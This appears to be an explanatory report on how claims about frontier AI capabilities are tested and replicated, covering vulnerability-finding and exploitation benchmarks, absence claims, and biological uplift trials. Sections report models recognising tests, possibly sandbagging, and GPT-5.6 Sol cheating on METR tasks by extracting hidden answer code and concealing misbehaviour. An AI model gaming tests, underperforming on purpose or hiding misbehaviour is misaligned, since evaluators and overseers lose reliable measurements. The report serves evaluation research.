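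A bigger problem came up after publication, when a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. Every model flagged the faulty version every time, but 12 of the 18 answers on the repaired version also reported a flaw, and three models never recognised the repair. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so that score alone is weak evidence that a model can even recognise a flaw.

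GPT-OSS-120b, the exception, was right in all six runs and was the only model to recover the OpenBSD flaw fully, so it is the best evidence for Fort's view. But it failed another AISLE test that several smaller models passed, which used a short piece of harmless code that looks dangerous. Fort took such reversals as a sign that ability varies a lot from task to task, though they could also be noise because each task used only one piece of code.

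The same information about false alarms was missing for Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that the public didn't know how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. Anthropic later published the share of reviewed reports that were real, but that doesn't show how often the model raises an alarm about code without the flaw, which is what AISLE's second test measures.

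AISLE later built a pipeline and reported finding the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model for under $100. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same pipeline on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a re-run qualified that result. This is a better replication than most because it kept the pipeline the same and changed the models.

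### Why did Semgrep and Vidoc disagree?

Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times, then repeated the test with only the faulty function. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into chunks. A separate copy then examined each chunk and could look at other files to check a suspected flaw.

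The table counts attempts in which a model's main finding was the right one. Vidoc required the finding to identify the same root cause as Anthropic's account. For Semgrep, the table includes findings that named the right function but got only part of the explanation right.

| Flaw and model | Semgrep, whole file | Semgrep, one function | Vidoc, file in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
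| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

The size of the pieces of code explains most of the disagreement. Vidoc's scaffold split the whole-file problem into a series of small ones, and Semgrep's results on small pieces were good too. The exception is GPT-5.4 on OpenBSD. It may have done badly by chance in Vidoc's three runs, or Vidoc may have rejected the kind of partial answers that the table counts for Semgrep.

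Semgrep's results are less clear-cut than its headline, which was that none of the models found the two flaws without extremely revealing hints. In two of eight attempts at the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained how the data got past a check. Semgrep scored this as partial because its top mark required the model to give the size of the overflow or the limit that allows it. No model got that mark on FreeBSD, even when given only the faulty function. Vidoc would probably have counted the two attempts as successes, and they matter more than the six misses when the claim is that a capability is unique.

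Semgrep's summary also contradicts its run-by-run results. In the summary, DeepSeek R1 has five misses and three empty answers on the single FreeBSD function, but in the detailed results it gets the right function in at least three attempts. The summary's numbers are those of the whole-file test, so this looks like a copying mistake. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because Semgrep published every attempt.

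Vidoc's title overstates its results in the opposite direction. At least one of the two models found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and one in Botan, an encryption library. Both only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, which encrypts connections. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model found a missing check in the right place but misidentified what it would let an attacker do. Vidoc didn't try to repeat Anthropic's working attack on FreeBSD.

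Vidoc said the model chose which lines to examine, but people who knew where the flaw was had chosen the file. In the FreeBSD case, the model split that file into 42 chunks. In its account, Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms there were in the other 41, or whether the agents could search the internet, where descriptions of the flaws were available by then.

These tests suggest that public models could already find at least some of the showcased flaws if someone pointed them to the right file and cut it into manageable pieces. They don't show whether the models could have picked that file out of a whole operating system without burying the real flaw under false alarms. One could test this by running the scaffold that Carlini and colleagues described on all of OpenBSD with Opus 4.6 and counting every report. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000. Ziegler writes that Anthropic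 planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model, so the comparison would have cost about $4,000 with the same number of tokens. None of the three companies ran it, though it would have been far more informative than another test on a file that people had already picked.

### Comparisons that included Mythos Preview

XBOW, Ziegler's company, could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic had invited it to. XBOW's main test uses open-source web applications, frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. A model gets 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if the system demonstrates a working attack. The test therefore covers both finding a vulnerability and exploiting it.

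Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 of 100 without the code, Mythos Preview would have missed 29. Ziegler doesn't give the pass rates in the text, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement was in practice. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was smaller. Per token, Mythos Preview was the most precise model XBOW had tested, but at equal cost it wasn't the best. Ziegler often preferred to let GPT-5.5 work for longer.

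The invitation came about two months before Ziegler's 12 May post, so XBOW probably tested a version older than the April release. If it did, the results may understate the capabilities of the version Anthropic's partners received.

Lee and Brumley tested only exploitation. They gave each model a known V8 flaw, the patch that fixed it and 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They left Chrome's usual defences on and counted the best of three attempts. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so with none in the common set-up and one in Codex. The Wilson intervals are about 30% to 59% for Mythos Preview and 0.4% to 13% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, far enough apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

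The gap doesn't seem to be mainly a matter of budget. Mythos Preview cost $204 per run on average and GPT-5.5 $51, so one run of Mythos Preview cost as much as four of GPT-5.5. But the weaker models mostly didn't run out of turns. They got stuck at many different points, often with plenty of turns left, which suggests that longer runs alone wouldn't have helped much.

*ExploitGym* shows a much smaller gap, with 157 working attacks for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5 on 898 known flaws. According to Cheng and colleagues, its main test switched off the usual security defences, gave each model two hours and ran each in its developer's recommended scaffold. Lee and Brumley object that the shared time limit didn't equalise effort, because some models took about eight times as many turns as others. It is also possible that Mythos Preview's advantage is greatest against strong defences, in which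 case both results are right but measure different things.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent all results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The verified results are stronger evidence than a company's unchecked score, but weaker than an independent run. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of the public models but not those of Mythos Preview. Outsiders can repeat most of the comparison, but not the Mythos Preview result that made it famous.

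Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training environments for developers of the most advanced models. Almost everyone who tested the claims had something to sell:

| Study | Claim it mainly tests | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | Recognition, as an argument against uniqueness | AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws and can use any model |
| Semgrep | Discovery within a given file | Sells a code scanner that can narrow the search for a model |
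| Vidoc Security | Discovery within a given file, as an argument against uniqueness | Sells a tool that finds and fixes flaws |
| Ziegler | Discovery and exploitation on websites | XBOW sells automated attacks on live sites to test them |
| Lee and Brumley | Exploitation and uniqueness | One author's company sells to AI developers; Anthropic supplied its own models' runs |

Like Fort, the other vendors recommended roughly what they sell. Ziegler concluded that a model needs a system that can probe live websites, and Semgrep concluded that ordinary software should first select the code for the model to read. Semgrep's published tables don't show this, because they compare giving the model the whole file with giving it only the function known to contain the flaw, so no software had to select the code. These commercial interests are a reason to read the methods closely, but they don't invalidate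 the measurements. Some results went against the company's interest, such as the false alarms AISLE published, which weakened its own headline claim.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence in June, concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. It was much less sure whether Mythos Preview was better at finding them. Anthropic's partners found many more vulnerabilities after they got access, but they were also spending far more on the search, and there was no good public test to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending.

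### A result with secret instructions

A similar dispute arose on a smaller scale in 2024. That April, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when given the public description of each, but only one without the descriptions. The other models they tested failed every time. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the agent's instructions and offered them only to people who asked.

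The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that simple attacks for most of these flaws were already on the internet, and that an agent with web search might just have looked them up. Outsiders didn't have the instructions or full logs, which would have helped settle this. They could build their own agent, but if it failed, the original team could reply that its own instructions had been better.

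Kang's group later took a more open approach with CVE-Bench, a public set of 40 flaws in web applications. Lee and Brumley cite a best result of 13% on it. The gap between that and the earlier 87% is far too large to be luck, but this isn't a failed replication, because the flaws, models and scaffolds had all changed. It does suggest that the earlier result was weak evidence about known flaws in general. Making the tasks public also allowed further checks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI now reports its own models' results on 34 of the 40.

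Withholding the instructions may have been reasonable in 2024, when few people knew how to build such agents. Giving them to a few independent researchers and letting those researchers publish the success rate they got would have had little downside.

### When the original model is gone

Even with complete instructions, nobody can reproduce a result if they can't run the original model. To keep their test repeatable, Lee and Brumley fixed the exact version of the operating system, the V8 code and everything it depends on, so that a rebuild years from now should behave the same way. They could fix every part except the models, most of which run on their developers' computers.

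A developer can withdraw such a model at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would discontinue Codex, a code-writing model (not the later scaffold of the same name). The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers.

A developer may change a model without announcing it, by replacing the checkpoint behind a name, changing the instructions added to every request or tightening the safeguards. A tester who gets a lower score the following month can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the model has changed. AISI avoided this confusion with Mythos Preview only because it knew it had received a newer checkpoint, and it warned that later versions of the same model can change estimates considerably. Outsiders who see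 only the name need at least a dated version number and a promise that the model behind that number will stay the same.

Models that people can download don't have this problem. Anyone who has saved GPT-OSS-120b can repeat AISLE's test in ten years, with the same parameters and the published prompts. Developers of other models could keep old checkpoints and let researchers use them under supervision, at least when a model's abilities influenced an important decision.

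A model's successes can still be checked after it is withdrawn if the testers keep the right files. Someone who has saved an attack written by Mythos Preview can run it against the same version of V8 and confirm that it works. But nobody can rerun a failed test on a withdrawn model with more tokens, better tools or clearer instructions, so the testers may never find out whether it could have passed.

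## Can anyone verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

It is harder to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a claim that it has one, because a failed attempt has many possible explanations. Outsiders can verify only that particular people, with particular tools and a particular budget, failed to get a dangerous result.

Release decisions still depend on claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, then test whether a new model has any of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it stated that the new models' hacking ability did not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*). Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility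 Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, complain of an "evidential inversion". They say that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more when they claim more, but claims that a model is below a danger threshold are among the hardest to reproduce.

### What do fifty failures show?

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out an attack 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 6% of the time. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

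A success rate just under 6% may be enough for an attacker. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about one chance in 13 of failing all 50 attempts. An attacker who tries that model 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> = 0.994. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, testers need 2,995 failures in a row. At the 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI allowed on its simulated networks, 2,995 attempts could use about 300 billion tokens.

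Even these bounds are too optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. They usually share a scaffold and instructions, and a flaw in either may make them all fail. In an invented example, the testers think it equally likely that the model can or can't do the task. If it can, it succeeds in 10% of attempts in a working set-up, but there is a 20% chance that something in the testers' set-up blocks it completely.

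- After 50 failures in one set-up, there is still a 17% chance that the model can do the task.
- After 5,000 failures in that set-up, the chance is still 17%.
- After five failures in each of ten set-ups, each with its own 20% risk of being faulty, the chance is about 2%.

It is usually better to vary the set-up than to repeat the same test. Semgrep failed eight times to find the OpenBSD flaw with Claude Opus 4.6, but Vidoc's different set-up worked. Another hundred attempts with Semgrep's set-up might only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion that the model couldn't find the flaw.

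After release, people will try far more set-ups than the testers did, and some will be more skilled or more patient. Outside testers are at a particular disadvantage. They often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### What does an absence claim assume?

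Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For a model that already exists, they identify three: that testers brought out its full ability, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers considered every relevant threat. Evidence could show that any of these assumptions is false.

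The assumption about elicitation fails as soon as anyone gets a much better result from the same checkpoint. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse by giving testers an advantage over the public. The testers could use a version without safety training and retrain it, while ordinary users get only monitored access. That advantage mostly disappears if people can download the model, because attackers can then modify it with few restrictions, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. To justify the assumption for harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative, testers would have to elicit close to its full abilities, and it is unclear how they could show that they had.

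Evaluators have to use stand-in tasks because nobody will let a model attack a real power station. But failing a stand-in is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability only if the model couldn't do the real task by another route. AISI's Cooling Tower network had this weakness in April. Mythos Preview got stuck on the network's office computers, which an attacker with direct access to the industrial equipment could skip.

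Stand-ins can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, it is easier to support a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails a tidy test will probably fail a messy version too. However, his data concern ordinary work inside technology companies, and an attacker can look for the tidiest target available.

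Testers can check only the threats they have thought of. A single case of harm by an untested route would refute their claim to have covered every threat. To cover misuse, they need to think of everything attackers would, which is difficult if the attackers work for a government. An autonomous AI system might also notice routes that no human would.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability also assume that later tools won't add much to what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart treat this partly as an elicitation problem, because people can improve a model's performance considerably after training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a system tested with restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools. A single old checkpoint that crosses the threshold in a new scaffold would refute the assumption.

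Developers who forecast what future models will be unable to do must also assume that lesser abilities, which serve as warning signs, will appear before the dangerous one and early enough for the developer to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption.

They want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think several of those assumptions can't currently be justified, so this would probably stop all work on the most capable models. A regulator that finds this too strict could still require developers to publish their assumptions. McCaslin and colleagues already ask what would prove a report's conclusion wrong. If developers answered that question for each assumption, outsiders would know what to look for.

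### Models that recognise tests

Testers also need the model to perform as well as it can. If it recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, it may do so in all 50 attempts, which is another reason those attempts aren't independent.

Models have become quite good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

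This shows what models can do when asked, but not how often they do it unprompted or whether they act on the answer. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They treat such statements as a lower bound on test awareness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

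Evidence also suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote a similar statement from the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

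Most of this evidence is about models behaving better in tests, which is a different problem from deliberately scoring badly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can underperform strategically, but that doesn't establish that they often do so without being asked. A developer therefore can't dismiss every low score as sandbagging, but it needs some reason to think the model tried.

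One partial check is to compare how often a model mentions being in a test during evaluations and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model Beam did so about as often in most of the safety evaluations as in real traffic. The exception was a test of attempts to talk Beam out of its safeguards, where its developer had expected more such remarks. This suggests that most of the tests weren't obviously artificial, although the comparison would miss a model that recognized a test without mentioning it.

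### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into several of these problems in June 2026 while assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, before its release. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

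| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the test measures reliably |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

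The cautious way to count cheating depends on the claim. Testers who want to show that Sol can do long tasks should count cheating as failure, since Sol didn't do the task they set. If they want to show that Sol can't do long tasks, they shouldn't count cheating as failure, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Under the second approach, the results put no useful upper limit on Sol's ability.

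METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That conclusion was probably right, since in November METR found that people still controlled AI research at Anthropic, which by then had newer models for internal use. But METR's argument about Sol depended partly on OpenAI's own numbers and on the assumption that progress had not suddenly sped up.

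METR also noted that Sol had concealed misbehaviour and had reasoned about the test environment. METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour had come to light, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes some sense, though it may sound unfalsifiable. Detected misbehaviour shows that the monitoring works at least sometimes, but it shows this only for misbehaviour as overt as Sol's. METR thinks that checking for subtler misbehaviour would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

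### What can a test at its ceiling rule out?

Besides the cheating, the Sol result had the problem that METR's test has few long tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that it can place the model's ability between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but with an interval from 5 to 66. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for a strong model can therefore depend heavily on how METR scores a handful of attempts.

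A test like this can still show that a strong model has at least a certain level of ability. It can also help rule out that level in a weaker model that fails the hard tasks, if the assumptions about elicitation hold. But it can't establish an upper limit on the ability of a model that solves nearly every task.

The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, but this takes time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, a METR employee predicted that colleagues might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure new models through the end of the year. METR published an update on 20 November. The same day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue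 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models fell far short of the best possible result, so the test is some evidence of a limit on what they can do. But it supports only the modest claim that these models, given METR's instructions, did not design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Other instructions might have worked better, and other judges might have been less strict.

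### How well can developers defend an absence claim?

The best way to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is often to compare it with an older model. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one its developer has already judged safe enough to release. If people have used the older model widely without serious harm, its record adds evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide.

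This doesn't work for a model that outperforms all its predecessors, which is usually the kind people worry about. A lower average score can also hide an improvement in one dangerous field, or a new ability such as operating a computer. And testers may no longer have access to the older model. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

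If there is no suitable older model, testers can look for a bottleneck, a necessary step towards harm that the new model can't help with. A beginner who got excellent advice on every other step would still fail at that one. This approach relies on experts being right that the step can't be avoided. Simulating most of the attack relies less on that judgement, and a trial with beginners, as in biology, can measure how much the model helps them.

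Developers can also leave a margin of safety by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level. This compensates for moderate mistakes in elicitation and some later improvement in tools, but progress can use up the margin quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, new models would use up a twofold margin in 3.6 months and a tenfold margin in about a year. The highest estimate for Sol was more than 20 times the lowest, so a margin that looks large under one way of counting may not exist under another.

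Setting the threshold before testing takes little effort and is useful, but it doesn't help when the measurement is too rough to show whether a model is above or below it.

One example is Anthropic's April judgement that Mythos Preview stayed below the company's threshold for automating AI research, which is two years of progress in one. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it included speeds both below and above a doubling. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic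 appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The April claim may still have been true, since it concerned one model and Anthropic had trained several more by November. But all of this suggests that a claim about AI research at Anthropic can go out of date in about half a year.

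A claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore have an expiry date. A developer might write that checkpoint M failed task T in ten attempts in each of eight scaffolds, that the testers could retrain the checkpoint, and that the claim expires after three months or as soon as anyone reports a better result. This is less reassuring than "the model can't do this", but outsiders can check it. When the claim expires, the developer can test again with the latest tools. This works best if the developer still controls access to the model.

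Monitoring after release can reveal abilities that testers missed, because users try things the testers didn't think of. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for cases where someone used it successfully for something dangerous, and restrict access when it finds one. By then, somebody may already have caused harm with the capability, and a skilled attacker may disguise the purpose of each request. A long period without detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, unless the developer can show that its monitoring would have caught the misuse. For example, it could have testers attempt the misuse without warning the monitoring staff.

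## How are claims about help with biological weapons tested?

AISI could let Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network and count how often it took over. There is no equivalent test for biological weapons that a sceptic could safely run, because a complete demonstration would require someone to make and use a weapon with a model's help. Even a partial demonstration could leave behind a dangerous organism or instructions for producing it.

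These claims also depend on the people using the AI system, because a chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself. Someone who wants a weapon already has textbooks and search engines, so the important measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Testers estimate uplift from substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory exercises, and then have to argue that the results apply to the real threat.

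### Where each substitute is weakest

Question sets are the cheapest substitute. Inferring a real threat from a high score means assuming that an attacker could obtain equally good answers, put them into practice in a laboratory and manage every other stage of the project. The inference is weakest where a person has to use the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports that one pre-release model exceeded all expert human scores on its question sets, but that results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out with software.

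Some question sets, such as *BioTIER* (2026), test refusals instead. *BioTIER* helps show whether a model's safeguards work, but not how much the model could help someone who got past them.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. Anthropic lists two such exercises for Claude Opus 4.5, one with CAISI. Experts can ask follow-up questions and catch mistakes that a fixed answer key would miss. But because they already know the field, they largely have to guess how a beginner would interpret the same answers.

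Written trials reduce some of this guesswork by testing real people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The weakest inference is that a better plan would lead to a working result, since participants don't have to handle equipment or recover from a failed experiment.

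Laboratory trials with harmless materials come closest to reproducing the threat. Their main weakness is that success in a well-stocked laboratory may not predict success in a secret project that somebody must equip, supply and complete. They are also expensive and slow, so developers rely mostly on the other methods.

How much AI helps depends on who the attacker is, so a single uplift figure for all attackers leaves out important differences. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can make more use of the same information by pooling skills and equipment. A state may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but a small gain could matter more in absolute terms.

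### From a classroom exercise to controlled trials

Early evidence was collected without a control group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023, starting with a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave participants information relevant to misuse. The exercise is apparently the one Soice and colleagues described in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023). Because no group used only the internet, nobody could tell how much of the information a search engine would have provided.

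In 2024 the research organisation RAND added that comparison. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time). OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 experts and 50 students using GPT-4, and found at most a mild uplift, also not significant. These results corrected the impression left by the classroom exercise, but the models tested are now several generations old, and a trial with only 15 teams could have missed a fairly large effect.

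More recent results vary widely. In a 2026 study of 57 novices who worked only on computers, access to models multiplied accuracy by 4.16. Of two laboratory pilots in 2025, with eight and ten participants, one found no evidence of uplift and the other found only a trend in the AI group's favour. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly, because answering questions, planning and physical work are different tasks. The contrast is still a reason to doubt that a fourfold gain on computer tasks would carry over to laboratory work.

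### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of physical laboratory work at the time of its publication. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous requests switched off.

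Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete a core sequence of three tasks.

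| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, calculated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The nine completions in the first row are too few to show that AI doesn't help novices make viruses, though news reports could easily have summarised the result that way. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The trial's own test would have shown a statistically significant benefit only if at least 13 people with AI had finished, compared with the five who finished without it, or about 2.6 times the rate.

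The interval shows the same problem. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with AI cutting that to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. In a companion survey, biologists and people with a strong forecasting record had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial doesn't rule out AI roughly doubling a novice's chances. But 4 successes in 77 are compatible only with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which refutes the prediction that about a quarter of novices with AI would succeed.

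Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. That would have been about 45 people, but only nine finished. At the success rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group.

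Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. But the researchers chose this model after seeing the results, the estimate's uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect, and success on one task falls far short of success on the whole sequence.

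The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. On the task that required choosing genetic material, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but got them right about as often, because the models often gave wrong answers. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

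### What preregistration and the control group added

Hong and colleagues registered their main question and hypothesis before participants started. If they hadn't, they could have led with a more striking result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). The registered question concerned the core sequence for all participants, so readers can see that this was one of several secondary results.

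The researchers registered the full statistical plan only after the trial had begun, replaced the planned test with one better suited to rare successes, and cut the threshold for success on one core task to a fifth of its original level after the sessions had ended. They explain that participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold. They made this last change before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either result, but it may have affected how many people counted as finishing.

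The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. Four of the 76 participants still reported occasional help from AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. This control group was the right one for measuring how much AI helps people who already have the internet. For deciding whether to release a new model, it would probably be better to compare that model with the ones people can already use, which would usually make the measured uplift smaller.

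The age of the models limits the trial more than any of this. Sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants who used Anthropic's models worked mostly with the Claude 4 series, since Opus 4.1 arrived only in the last week, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper was published. A clear benefit from the older models would probably have carried over to newer ones, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that newer models wouldn't help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

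### Rules for trials of this kind

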